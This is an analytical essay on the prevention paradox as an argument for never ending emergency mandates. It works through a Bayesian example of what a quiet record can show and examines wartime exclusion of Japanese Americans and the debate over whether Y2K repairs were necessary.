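# The prevention paradox as an argument for never ending an emergency mandate

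## The argument, and what a quiet record can and cannot show

The prevention paradox, in the sense that became common during the COVID-19 pandemic, is the claim that successful prevention hides the threat. If a flood barrier holds, the people behind it see no flood, and after enough dry years some of them wonder why they are paying for it. The claim is especially relevant to emergency mandates, through which a government gives a body exceptional powers or tasks, meant to be temporary, to meet a specific threat. Whoever eventually decides whether to end such a mandate has to rely mostly on a quiet record, a period in which the feared harm did not occur while the mandate was in force.

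Defenders of a mandate can turn the quiet into a reason for keeping it. Their argument runs in a loop:

1. A government declares a threat.
2. It sets up a body, or gives an existing one new powers, and the body acts.
3. The feared harm does not occur.
4. The body's defenders credit the quiet to the body.
5. They conclude that the harm would come if the body closed, so the body must stay, and the next quiet period takes them back to step 3.

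Nothing in the loop supplies an end date. A body that performs perfectly stays, and so does a body that guards against nothing.

Critics can use the same facts to argue the opposite. They accept the first three steps, then conclude from the quiet that the threat was never serious, that the body achieved nothing and that it should close. The dispute is about what would have happened without the body, which neither side has observed, so each side assumes what it already believed.

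A body with emergency powers over advanced AI would face the same pair of arguments. Nobody seems to have argued openly that such a body should never close, but the argument is easy to foresee because people have already used its steps in disputes over pandemics and wartime security.

### Rose's paradox and its relatives

The phrase "prevention paradox" originally had a different meaning. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used it in 1981, writing about heart disease, to describe how a measure can do a great deal for a population but very little for each person who takes part. The German philosopher Markus Gabriel (2021), in *Das Präventionsparadox-Paradox*, gives the example of seat belts, which reduce a country's road deaths even though most drivers never have a crash in which the belt would help them. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* restates the underlying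 arithmetic, which is that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In figures that Rose used, mothers under thirty had the lowest risk of having a child with Down's syndrome but accounted for about half the cases, because they had 78% of the births. These claims can be checked by ordinary counting, and they do not concern whether a threat is visible or when a programme should end.

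The looser sense spread in 2020. Christian Drosten, the virologist who became Germany's best-known scientific voice on the pandemic, told the *Guardian* that Germans could see their hospitals coping and did not understand why their shops had to shut. "This is the prevention paradox," he said in the interview, as quoted by the health news site CodeBlue. Some writers treat the two senses as one. The health-policy essay *COVID-19*, for example, calls the hidden benefits of lockdowns a modern example of Rose's paradox. Arguments over emergency mandates concern the looser sense.

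A related term, the preparedness paradox, causes further confusion. It refers to the mistaken belief that preparation was unnecessary because little harm occurred, when the preparation is what prevented the harm. People often apply the term to the Y2K computer bug, although they still dispute how much the repairs had to do with how little went wrong. Applying the term to a disputed case assumes that the preparation worked, so the term cannot be used as evidence that it did.

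A self-defeating prophecy is a forecast that leads people to prevent what it forecasts. In *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it*, the philosopher of science Maarten Boudry applies this idea to the Imperial College London report of 16 March 2020. The report projected about half a million British deaths if the virus spread unchecked, and about 250,000 under the milder measures the government then favoured. Within days the government changed course. When the lead author, Neil Ferguson, lowered his expected death toll, sceptics said he had admitted he was wrong. Ferguson replied that his forecast for an uncontrolled epidemic had not changed. Boudry argues that a critic of the lockdown should compare its costs with the deaths that would have occurred without it, not the deaths that did occur. He concedes that the forecast may have been wrong for other reasons,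 such as a bad assumption in the model, but the low toll could not show whether it was.

Successful prevention does hide the danger it averts, at least in epidemics. *Mechanics of pandemics* describes how this happens when a disease often needs intensive care, hospitals have limited room, and preventive measures keep them from collapsing. Infections then have to stay so rare that most people know nobody who is ill, and their own experience gives them almost no information about the danger. According to *How social learning shapes the efficacy of preventative health behaviors*, the better a preventive strategy works, the more the public demands an end to it before the threat has passed. The mandate's defenders therefore start from something true, but they infer too much from the quiet.

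### Ten quiet years in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a belief. In the odds form, which Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* states compactly, it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable one hypothesis is than another before the observation, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If two hypotheses start out equally probable and the observation is three times as probable under one of them, the posterior odds are three to one in favour of that hypothesis. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains how the rule extends to any number of hypotheses. One multiplies the prior odds of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation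 under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose an emergency body has existed for ten years without a disaster, and an observer initially considered three hypotheses equally likely. The first is that there is no threat, so the chance of disaster is zero. The second is that the threat is real and the body works, which leaves a 1% chance of disaster each year. The third is that the threat is real and the body is useless, so the chance is 20% each year. If the years are independent, the probability of ten quiet years is 1 under the first hypothesis, 0.99^10 (about 0.90) under the second, and 0.8^10 (about 0.11) under the third.

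| Hypothesis | Yearly chance of disaster | Probability of ten quiet years | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat absent | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Threat real, body works | 1% | 0.904 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Threat real, body useless | 20% | 0.107 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

The quiet record has nearly ruled out the hypothesis that the body is useless. It has done very little to show whether the threat is absent or the body is working, and the decision to close the body depends on that distinction, since closing it is safe in the first case but not in the second. Both sides can also truthfully say that the record has strengthened their position. The probability of the critic's hypothesis, that the threat is absent, rose from 0.33 to 0.50, and the probability of the defender's, that the body is working, rose from 0.33 to 0.45. Both increases came at the expense of the hypothesis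 that the body is useless, which few people in the argument hold.

Waiting does not help much, because the likelihood ratio between absent threat and working body is only about 1.1 after ten quiet years and would take roughly 230 to reach ten. A quiet decade therefore does little to bring people who disagree closer together. A defender who began at nine to one in favour of the working body over the absent threat would still be at about eight to one.

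The figures are invented, but varying them shows that the more protection the defenders claim for the body, the less a quiet record can count against it. If they claim less, for example that the body leaves a 5% yearly chance of disaster, ten quiet years have a probability of only 0.60 on their hypothesis, and its posterior probability falls to 0.35, against 0.59 for the hypothesis that the threat is absent. If they claim that the body stops every disaster, the likelihood ratio is exactly one, and a quiet record of any length has no bearing on whether to close the body.

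A quiet record does not prove that the danger is over. In the example, after ten quiet years there is still a 45% chance that the threat is real and that only the body is holding it back. What to do at such odds depends on how much harm each mistake would do, and a rule for closing a mandate has to settle that separately. But quiet does not prove that the danger remains either, whatever figures one chooses. It would count in favour of a danger only if it were more probable with the danger than without it, and without the danger it is certain. Critics can likewise say that quiet does not prove the body was needed, but not that it proves the body was unnecessary.

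General John DeWitt made the unsound inference plainly. On 14 February 1942, ten weeks after Pearl Harbor, he asked for the power to exclude people of Japanese descent from the American West Coast. *Personal Justice Denied*, the later report of the congressional Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, quotes him calling the absence of sabotage "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken". The commission answered that it would be hard to devise "a more vicious, less professional piece of military reasoning". The same inference appears in an official wartime plan quoted in the Oregon Secretary of State's *An Enemy in the Midst*, where the lack of proven sabotage is taken to confirm that the "Fifth Column", a hidden network working for the enemy, might be well disciplined.

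A weaker version of DeWitt's thought has some merit. A fifth column under orders to wait for an invasion would have stayed quiet, so the quiet was no evidence against that kind. But it was evidence against any kind that would have struck early, so it lowered the probability that there was a fifth column at all. In the ten-year example, likewise, the probability that the threat is real and the body works rises, while the probability that the threat is real, whether or not the body works, falls from 0.67 to 0.50. Defenders of an established body can also claim that it caused the quiet, but DeWitt could not claim this for the exclusion because he was writing before it began.

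### Unfalsifiable and untested

An argument for keeping a mandate is unfalsifiable when its supporters count every possible record in its favour. They take quiet as a sign that the body works, and a disaster as a sign that the threat is real and the body needs more power. If the body blocks attacks, they conclude that the enemy is active, and if there are no attacks to block, they conclude that the body has deterred them. Someone who reasons in all four of these ways will keep the mandate whatever happens.

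Probability theory rules this out for anyone who wants consistent beliefs. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that someone who expects evidence for a hypothesis must also expect evidence against it, and that the two must balance when each possible change in belief is weighted by its probability. In the example, before the ten years begin, the observer gives a probability of 0.67 to a quiet decade, which would raise the working-body hypothesis from 0.33 to 0.45. The remaining 0.33 goes to a decade with at least one disaster, which would lower the hypothesis to about 0.10. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.33, the starting probability, so a defender who would raise the probability after a quiet decade must be willing to lower it after a disaster.

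Defenders can partly reply that a disaster would show beyond doubt that the threat was real, and a real threat is a reason to have some protective body. But the disaster would also make the odds about nine to one that the existing body is useless. That supports replacing or rebuilding the body, which differs from the loop's conclusion.

An argument is merely untested when some possible record would count against it but nobody has yet obtained that record. Suppose the head of a weapons inspectorate says that the inspectorate should close if three years of unrestricted searches find no live weapons programme. Until the searches take place, there is no reason to believe or disbelieve the case for keeping it open, but the case can fail. Whether an argument is untested or unfalsifiable depends on what evidence its defenders will accept against it, so an argument can change from one to the other.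 If the three years of searches find nothing and the head decides that the programme must be unusually well hidden, the argument has become unfalsifiable.

Gabriel's essay contains both conditions, though he does not separate them. He was writing in May 2021 about the *Bundesnotbremse*, the "federal emergency brake" by which Germany had tightened its pandemic restrictions that spring. Forecasters had warned of six-figure daily infections, which never came. Gabriel objects that those who invoke the loose prevention paradox treat the absence of catastrophe as proof that the measures worked and never as a sign that they were superfluous. Such an argument can always be applied, he writes, and so explains nothing. This is right about people who would accept no counter-evidence, but Gabriel then produces some. Infections were also falling in Italy, Spain and Switzerland, where a German law could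 not have had any effect. The claim that the emergency brake caused the German decline was therefore testable, and he had partly tested it.

A mandate may continue even after the officials in charge conclude that it is unjustified. According to the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, the secretary of war, his assistant secretary and the army's chief of staff had concluded by the spring of 1943 that nothing justified excluding loyal Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The exclusion lasted until December 1944. The commission found no plausible military reason for the delay of eighteen to twenty months and attributed it to politics, including waiting for the presidential election. Better evidence would not have shortened the delay, because the officials already had the evidence and kept their opinion from the public.

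### Observations that can separate the hypotheses

A quiet record gives nearly the same support to the hypothesis that there is no threat as to the hypothesis that the emergency body is working. Choosing between them requires an observation that is more likely under one than the other. Four kinds of such observation are available in principle.

One way to tell is to look at places without the protection. Drosten did this in passing when he complained that Germans were not looking at New York or Spain. Boudry does it with Italy, whose epidemic in March 2020 was about ten days ahead of those in other European countries, and whose overwhelmed hospitals showed what the others were trying to avoid. A year later Gabriel also pointed to Italy, to argue that infections fell without the German law. The two uses are compatible, because Boudry's comparison bears on whether the threat was real and Gabriel's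 on whether one particular measure was holding it back. Gabriel's is weaker, because the other countries had restrictions of their own, and he mentions season and vaccination as possible reasons why the forecasts failed. His comparison leaves the law's defenders with something to explain, but it doesn't show that the law did nothing. No comparison of this kind exists for a global threat, or for a body whose protection reaches everywhere.

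Precursors are observable events that tend to come before the harm, such as near misses, blocked attempts or faults found in testing. In the ten-year example, suppose the body stops nineteen out of every twenty attempts and notices the ones it stops. A 20% yearly chance of an attempt then becomes a 1% chance of disaster, as before, but the body should also see about two blocked attempts in a decade. The probability of ten years with neither a disaster nor a blocked attempt is only 0.107 on this hypothesis, whereas it is 1 if the threat is absent. Such a record is therefore more than nine times as likely if the threat is absent, compared with 1.1 times when the observer knows only that there was no disaster.

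The wartime exclusion had a precursor that people could check. DeWitt's final report alleged that someone on shore had been in radio contact with enemy submarines. In a Justice Department memorandum, Ennis listed this among the report's "numerous false statements" and recorded that his department, the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission were in dispute with the War Department over them. Attorney General Francis Biddle told the interior secretary in *Memo from Francis Biddle to Harold Ickes on DeWitt's Final Report* (1944) that the communications commission had refuted parts of the report. Unlike the absence of sabotage, the alleged signals gave investigators something to look for, and their findings counted against the threat. Checking precursors doesn't help, however, if a body deters people from even trying, because the precursors will then be missing too and both sides would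 again predict an empty file.

Measuring the hazard directly avoids having to wait for events. The hazard is the underlying source of possible harm, such as the water behind a dam or the virus in a population. How much a search for it can show depends on the search's sensitivity, the probability that it finds the hazard if the hazard is there. If the search raises no false alarms, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the hazard is absent by one divided by the probability of missing a hazard that exists. A search that would find the hazard nine times in ten multiplies those odds by ten. This is as much evidence as 230 quiet years provide in the example above, and the search may take a few months.

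The less thorough a search is, the weaker the evidence when it finds nothing. *How social learning shapes the efficacy of preventative health behaviors* cites estimates that undocumented COVID-19 infections in 2020 outnumbered documented ones by about ten to one. Surveillance that misses this many infections can still detect a large epidemic, because some of the many cases will be documented. Near the end of an outbreak, with only a handful of infections left, it could easily report zero cases while some remained. Anyone who cites a clean search as a reason to close an emergency body therefore has to show what the search would have detected if the threat remained.

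Withdrawal is the most direct test. Under the second hypothesis, the yearly chance of disaster rises from 1% to 20% once the body has gone, so a little over ten quiet years favour the hypothesis that the threat is absent by ten to one. Vaccination shows how the test can instead reveal a real threat. Franzkowiak's *Präventionsparadox*, an entry in the German public health institute's glossary, describes how vaccination makes a disease rare, people forget what it looks like, and the vaccine's side effects begin to seem worse than the infection. Fewer people then accept the vaccine and outbreaks return, which may persuade people to accept it again. The returning outbreaks are good evidence that the vaccine had been working, but that evidence comes only after people have fallen ill.

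Refusing to lift any restriction also limits what people can learn about whether the restrictions work. Gabriel complains that Germany could not find out whether people caught the virus in museums, because the museums were shut. A restriction that covers everyone leaves no unrestricted group for comparison, which might have shown whether to keep the restriction or end it. Lifting one restriction at a time, with measurements and a way to restore it, recovers some of that comparison at lower risk. This only works if the harm appears soon after the restriction is lifted and restoring the restriction can still stop it.

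## Y2K: did the repairs produce the quiet rollover?

On 1 January 2000 the world's computers went from 1999 to 2000 with very little trouble. Governments and companies had spent the previous few years, and hundreds of billions of dollars, looking for faults that the new date might set off. John Koskinen coordinated the American effort from the White House. In the interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), less than three weeks after the date, he said the smooth change showed that the work had succeeded, not that the problem had never been serious. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the economist John Quiggin instead took the smooth change as vindication of the sceptics. He had been telling Australian newspaper readers since 1998 that the fears were overblown.

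The quiet rollover alone cannot show whether the repairs prevented serious failures or few would have happened anyway, but there is other evidence. Engineers had set clocks forward to see what would break, many of the faults were due to appear before January 1, 2000, and some countries had prepared much less than others.

### The fault and its repair

When computer storage was expensive, programmers saved space by writing years with two digits, and they kept doing so after storage became cheaper. A program that subtracts two-digit years to work out the age of someone born in 1960 gets 39 in 1999 (99 − 60) but −60 in 2000 (00 − 60). Sorting and comparing dates also go wrong because 00 comes before 99, so a bank card that expires in 2000 seems to have expired in 1900. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes an insurer that sent out renewals offering cover from 1996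 to 1900. Thomas is a software engineer who ran Deloitte's international Y2K services for several years in the 1990s.

Several related faults added to the work. Some clocks in personal computers could not roll over to 2000, some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the end of a file, and others had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year. Some embedded systems, the small computers inside machines such as lifts, factory controllers and medical devices, also relied on dates. Embedded systems caused the most alarm because nobody knew which of them used the date.

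Organisations had four main ways to deal with a faulty system:

- **Date expansion.** Programmers rewrote every year with four digits, in the programs and in the stored data. This was the most lasting repair and the most expensive, because every connected system had to change in step.
- **Windowing.** Programmers kept two digits and added a rule for guessing the century, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper, but it stops working when the dates run past the end of the window.
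- **Replacement.** The organisation bought a new system.
- **Clock rollback.** Operators set the machine's clock back some years and put up with the wrong date. This cost almost nothing and only postponed the problem.

Estimates of the total cost are rough. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) collects several. The US Department of Commerce put American spending at about $100 billion, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government. The research firm International Data Corporation put it at $134 billion, and the technology consultancy Gartner at $150 billion to $225 billion. For the whole world, International Data Corporation estimated $320 billion and a *Newsweek* journalist $500 billion. The usual range is $300 billion to $500 billion, which Thomas calls "not well evidenced".

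Nobody had agreed on what counted as a Y2K cost. A company that replaced an ageing system in 1998 could include the whole price, although it would soon have needed a new system anyway. The Department of Commerce noted at the time that some of the spending only brought forward such replacements. Part of the money therefore paid for ordinary upgrades, so it was not all wasted even if the date fault was harmless.

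### The case for the repairs

The Senate committee judged that the effort was justified and the spending necessary because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 suggested that doing less would be too dangerous. That reasoning could justify the decision even if the danger later turned out to be small. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) told other senators that it could not predict what would happen on the day of the rollover, because "the data simply does not exist".

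In *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University makes the stronger claim that world trade would have been seriously disrupted without the repairs. He was reporting on a conference in late January 2000 where Y2K managers from governments and large companies compared notes. Most were surprised at how little had gone wrong. An engineer from the American electricity industry's research institute told an annoyed questioner that his colleagues had thought the grid would work but had not been sure.

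Umpleby mentions two usual replies to people who doubt that there was a problem. One is that many knowledgeable executives paid for repairs, which is weak evidence because they may have had other reasons to pay. The other is that some equipment did fail, so more would have failed without the repairs. That is surely right, but it doesn't show how much the extra failures would have mattered. According to the conference, 80% of the failures that did occur were insignificant, 16% caused brief interruptions and 4% caused significant ones. Those percentages may understate the danger, because organisations tended to repair their most important systems first.

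Better evidence comes from tests in which engineers moved a clock forward and watched what happened. Thomas lists faults found before the rollover, several of them through such tests.

| System | What the fault did or would have done | Where Thomas got it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile | Left the missile unable to fire | *The Times*, 1998 |
| A Swedish nuclear reactor | Shut the reactor down when its computers met the new date | A list on a website |
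| A Chrysler assembly plant | Stopped anyone entering or leaving, and stopped the time clocks | An international Y2K advisory |
| The food company Kraft's factory controllers | Affected about 3 of 832 controllers | The same advisory |
| Ships examined by the US Coast Guard | Loss of steering, and failure of fire detection | The same website |
| BP's oil platforms | Significant disruption from a single error | His own consultants |
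| Visa card terminals | About 10% could not handle cards expiring after 1999 | A news report |

A clock test can show what an unrepaired system would have done, which a quiet rollover cannot. But Thomas's list has weaknesses. Some of the items reached him second-hand, he had sold Y2K services himself, and anyone choosing examples will pick striking ones. Only the Kraft and Visa entries show how many systems were sound.

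The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that the Ministry of Defence identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, of which about 1,700 were critical. It adds that 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all the vulnerable systems or only the critical ones. Even if they cover only the critical ones, about 600 systems needed some repair. The telephone company Bell Atlantic, which spent nearly $400 million, also reported finding serious faults. Paul Lacouture, a senior executive there, told Nextgov (1999) that he did not think the concern was hype at all.

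### The case for "fix on failure"

Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some problems, which he describes as relatively minor. He argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted, and that "fix on failure" would have been enough for most systems. Under that policy, an organisation repairs a date fault only after it shows up, as it does with other bugs.

He gives several reasons. Computers have always been unreliable, so offices know how to keep working when one fails. Where a failure would be intolerable, designers add an independent backup or make the machine fail safely, as with level-crossing gates that close when the power goes off. Date arithmetic was notorious for errors, so a competent designer would not have let anything vital depend on it. Every leap year since the 1960s must have produced many wrong dates, and the public heard nothing about them.

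Quiggin made an exception for "a few mission-critical systems", and twenty-five years after the rollover he went further. Replying in *Y2K* to programmers who had commented on his essay, he agreed that the repairs had succeeded in large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates. He objected to how other organisations were treated, citing a government body on whose board he had sat. It mainly produced reports and had no such systems, yet the official advice extended to checking the microwave oven. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether to repair a bank's central computer than about how many systems deserved the same treatment.

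They also disagree about timing. Fix on failure works if failures come a few at a time, because programmers can deal with each in turn. Thomas thought Y2K differed from ordinary bugs because it could make many systems fail at once. He describes an aluminium plant whose controllers could not cope with the 366th day of 1996. The whole system shut down, damaging equipment. A sister plant ran the same software, but its operators heard the news in time to override it by hand, which they could not have done if both plants had failed at once.

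### How many chips would have failed

Testing changed expectations most for embedded systems. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, analysis of test results had lowered the estimate to 0.001%. Thomas cites a British government estimate of about 7 billion embedded systems worldwide in 1996. On that total, the revision lowers the expected number of failures from at least 140 million to about 70,000.

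Repairs can hardly explain the drop. To cut the failure rate from 2% to 0.001%, engineers would have had to find and replace 1,999 of every 2,000 faulty chips in about a year. The earlier projection must have been badly wrong or based on a different definition of failure. Evidence supports the second possibility. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with backing from the United Nations and the World Bank, found that a "failure" in embedded equipment often meant that managers received wrong information while the machine kept running. A device that printed the wrong year could fail a compliance test without endangering anyone.

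The 0.001% figure should also be treated with care. The committee did not describe the analysis behind it or the kinds of chip it covered. Kraft found date problems in about 0.4% of its factory controllers, roughly 400 times the committee's rate. Both figures could be right, since a factory controller is more likely to use the date than the average chip, but an average over all chips is a poor guide to date problems in a chemical plant.

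The low figure also arrived too late to save much money. Quiggin argues that people could have reached the same conclusion earlier by reasoning. Changing the battery in such a device wipes its date, so a device that depended critically on the date would already have failed in ordinary use. He concludes that embedded systems were "basically immune". This is a good argument about most chips, but the aluminium plant shows that it does not cover all.

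### Faults that appeared before the date

Systems that process future dates have to handle the year 2000 before it arrives. A bank handles cards that expire in 2000 several years earlier, and a company whose financial year begins in July 1999 may already call it fiscal 2000. Gartner therefore expected failures to be spread over several years. An earlier US Senate report describes Gartner's model, which used quarterly data from more than 15,000 companies and government organisations in 87 countries. The model showed problems rising quickly in 1999 and peaking some time after 1 January 2000. Quiggin gives the forecast proportions as about 35% of failures during 1999, 10% on 1 January and 55% during the rest of 2000.

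If Gartner's forecast was right, he reasoned, 2000 would have roughly twice as many failures as 1999. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so his best estimate for critical failures in 2000 was also zero, even if everyone stopped making repairs.

The reasoning is sound and uses evidence that was available before the rollover, but its strength depends on how many systems people had already repaired. Suppose that nobody had repaired anything and that critical failures occurred independently. If five were due in 2000, two or three should have appeared in 1999, and the chance of seeing none would be about 7%. A year without any would therefore be strong evidence against a large number to come. But Thomas recalls that most companies had aimed to finish their repairs by December 1998. If those repairs had removed 95% of the critical faults, the chance of seeing no critical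 failures in 1999 would be about one in three, even if there would have been forty in 2000 without repairs.

Like the quiet rollover, the calm of 1999 largely leaves open whether the earlier repairs were necessary. It does support Quiggin's claim that by the middle of that year further repairs had little left to prevent. To show that the earlier repairs were unnecessary, he would need evidence from organisations that had done nothing. He says some organisations that entered fiscal 2000 were poorly prepared, but he does not count them or say how they fared.

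The test is also weaker for embedded systems than for office software. A payroll program processes future dates, but a simple clock in a machine does not reach the year 2000 until the year arrives. Gartner's chart, which the Senate committee reprinted, shows a separate spike for embedded systems. The chip tests, rather than a calm 1999, could have ruled out that spike.

Minor failures, however, were common before the rollover. Quiggin quotes the final report of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired. It cites surveys in which over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches. The public had noticed almost none of them. These glitches are precursors, and they are evidence that the fault was real. But the council concluded from them that organisations could fix most Y2K problems without inconveniencing anybody, which is very close to what Quiggin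 had been arguing.

The figure is less helpful on the faults that mattered most, because it does not distinguish a misprinted letter from a stopped production line. Many of these companies also had repair teams already at work when the glitch appeared. A more visible failure came in the last week of 1999, when card terminals supplied by the British bank HSBC, which looked four working days ahead, reached dates in 2000 and began refusing cards. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales, according to a press account that Thomas reproduces. The failure was expensive for the shops but minor for the country, and it lasted only until the supplier fixed it or the new year arrived.

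### A sceptic's survey

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, was one of the few people to publish an organisation's findings before 1 January 2000. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), dated 11 December, describes a check of the university's systems across more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges. These institutions included hospital laboratories, particle accelerators, hotel-like colleges and an aerial photography unit, so they resembled a large sample of small and medium-sized businesses.

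Anderson initially took the risk seriously. In 1996 he bought a secluded country house with a wood stove and a well, partly because of the possibility of chaos. In July 1998 he told colleagues that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. The survey changed his mind. Most systems were fine, and most of the faulty ones only needed someone to reset the date in January. Others would show a wrong date that their users could ignore. The university had to replace a few devices, including some laboratory counters and intruder alarms, but he found a workaround for each. If an electronic door lock failed, a carpenter could fit a metal one in half an hour.

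He concluded that most of the preparation effort had been wasted, and that a small business owner who had done nothing was probably acting rationally. He reached this conclusion by examining the systems before the date, so the quiet rollover did not influence it.

Some expensive equipment, such as medical scanners, would have failed without new software, but the manufacturers supplied it in time. Anderson set these systems aside when he judged how serious the remaining faults were. That is a fair way to judge whether Cambridge needed a large programme of its own, but a less fair way to judge whether anyone needed to repair anything. The university could safely do little partly because its suppliers had done the work.

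Anderson also remained worried about banks. In 1986 he had worked for one that was installing accounting software with two-digit years. His manager worked out that 180-day deposits would start to fail 180 days before the millennium, then 90-day deposits, and finally ordinary current accounts. The bank installed the software anyway and later spent a fortune on repairs. Even in December 1999, Anderson would not have been surprised if a big company had collapsed because it had not fixed its central systems.

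### Italy, Russia and the small firms

Countries that prepared less are the closest thing to a comparison group. In the late 1990s, Anderson noticed that British companies such as BT and Unilever were each spending more than £100 million while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, did nothing, so one side had to be wrong. In Italy, the best-known case, the official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. In November, a British business group advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Little went wrong in any of these countries.

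Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries did more than outsiders could see. Umpleby reports that when Italy's coordinator finally approached the utilities, they told him the problem was already fixed. Multinational companies had been working with them without informing the government. Latecomers could also use what others had learned. The International Y2K Cooperation Center notes that repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, but only a few pennies once automated tools had improved. Many organisations abroad rolled their clocks back. In Russia and Ukraine, where the automatic controls of some power stations had date faults, operators ran the plants by hand. Much of the world also had fewer computers that could fail.

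Quiggin accepts the last point for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread. He adds that if old software was the danger, less advanced countries that still relied on 1970s mainframes should have suffered most. He also finds the idea of borrowing unconvincing. Under the official account, people had to check huge numbers of devices one by one, and a country cannot borrow a check of its own devices. He argues that if borrowing did work, Australia should have waited and borrowed too.

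His objection about individual checks is only half right. Once someone finds that a model of controller is faulty, everyone else can look for that model and ignore the rest. Umpleby points out that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused most concern in power, water and gas networks. Quiggin's last point is harder to answer. Someone had to do the first tests and write the tools, so not every country could have waited. But a single country could have, and Australia was no more obliged to go first than Italy was.

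The Cooperation Center divided each country's Y2K spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a crude measure of how computerised it was. The result was about $195 for the United States, $97 for Italy and $38 for Venezuela. Italy's spending was therefore not negligible, at about half the American level by this measure. But the comparison overstates Italy's relative effort, because the United States had been spending for years before 1999. Using the Commerce Department's figure of $100 billion for the whole American effort, and assuming that Italy spent nothing before 1999, the Italian figure falls to about a sixth of the American one.

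Italy's quiet rollover is therefore fairly good evidence that a country could safely do much less work, do it later, and concentrate on essential services, but poor evidence that it could do nothing. Bulgaria came closer to doing nothing. It spent $2 on the same index, compared with $318 in Sweden, and the Cooperation Center reported no serious disruption of critical services at national level in any country. However, telephone lines are a poor guide to how much a power station depends on software, so part of the difference in spending may reflect a smaller problem in Bulgaria.

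Minor failures abroad may also have gone uncounted. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the official website, although reliable news services had described many. Governments can overlook a failure as small as a jammed ticket machine, but they would not overlook a national blackout, so the comparison is still good evidence about large failures.

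Small firms' experience supports the same conclusion. The United States had more than 23 million of them, and many had not prepared, yet there were few reports of trouble. Quiggin infers that most successfully fixed problems as they appeared. Britain is a less useful comparison because its government's campaign claimed that 86% of small and medium-sized businesses were ready. The committee's list of glitches includes some firms that plainly had not prepared. Shops that ignored a free upgrade to their card software charged customers twice, and a small trucking company in Portland could not open its accounts. These failures were annoying, but they did not cause the wider collapse that people had feared.

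### Which systems needed the work

The evidence suggests that repairs to critical systems prevented failures. Engineers found faults in these systems by testing them, the most prominent sceptic agrees that fixing them was right, and Anderson, another sceptic, knew of a bank whose accounts would have stopped working. It is less clear how bad the damage would have been. The British tax authority spent £30 million on its systems and estimated that a failure could have cost up to ten times as much. On those figures, the repairs were worth the money if the chance of such an expensive failure was above one in ten. However, the authority made the estimate itself, and nobody has published the probability.

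For ordinary systems the evidence favours fix on failure, but only if somebody notices the failure, as they soon would if a cash register stopped working. Thomas describes a program used by nine British hospitals that began to miscalculate women's ages in January 2000. Its results still looked normal, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some who should have been classed as high-risk were told that they needed no further testing. The error was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies born with the condition. A system that gives plausible wrong answers may do irreversible harm before anyone notices, even if nobody had thought of it as critical infrastructure.

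Most embedded chips were never at risk from the date change, so the repairs explain little of why they kept working in 2000. The exceptions were in industrial controllers and similar equipment, where the faults were few but could stop a plant.

Quiggin's claim that most of the money was wasted is therefore plausible but unproven. It depends on how much of the spending went to ordinary systems and harmless chips and how much bought useful new equipment, which the available estimates do not show. Repairs also caused some failures. The Pentagon lost two and a half hours of satellite intelligence on the night of the rollover because of a faulty fix, and a full account would have to subtract such losses from the benefits.

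### Blame and the missing evaluation

Quiggin agrees that consultants profited from the scare but does not think they invented it. He explains the spending by the blame that managers faced. A manager who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would get modest credit for saving money but take the blame if anything broke. Recommending that everything be checked carried almost no risk, because the absence of serious problems "could always be attributed to the success of the remediation program". The threat of lawsuits made the imbalance worse, especially in the United States, where a jury would have little sympathy for a company that had knowingly left a famous bug alone. He thinks this is why English-speaking countries, which share a similar law of negligence, spent more than Italy did.

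Thomas's recollections fit this account. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that they could not approve accounts without proof of readiness. Some suppliers exploited this demand by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy replacements. None of this shows that a given repair was useless. But people afraid of blame will pay for an unnecessary repair as readily as a necessary one, so the amount they spent is poor evidence of the size of the threat.

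The same imbalance meant there was little interest in evaluating the work afterwards. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and Quiggin complains that the government accounted for it in a self-congratulatory 17-page report that made no attempt to compare costs and benefits. The American council's final report, about 30 pages without appendices, mostly described the council's activities. The people who had run the programmes had no reason to look for waste, and almost nobody in authority had opposed the work. Quiggin suggests officially appointing someone to argue the sceptical side, as the Catholic Church once did when it considered candidates for sainthood.

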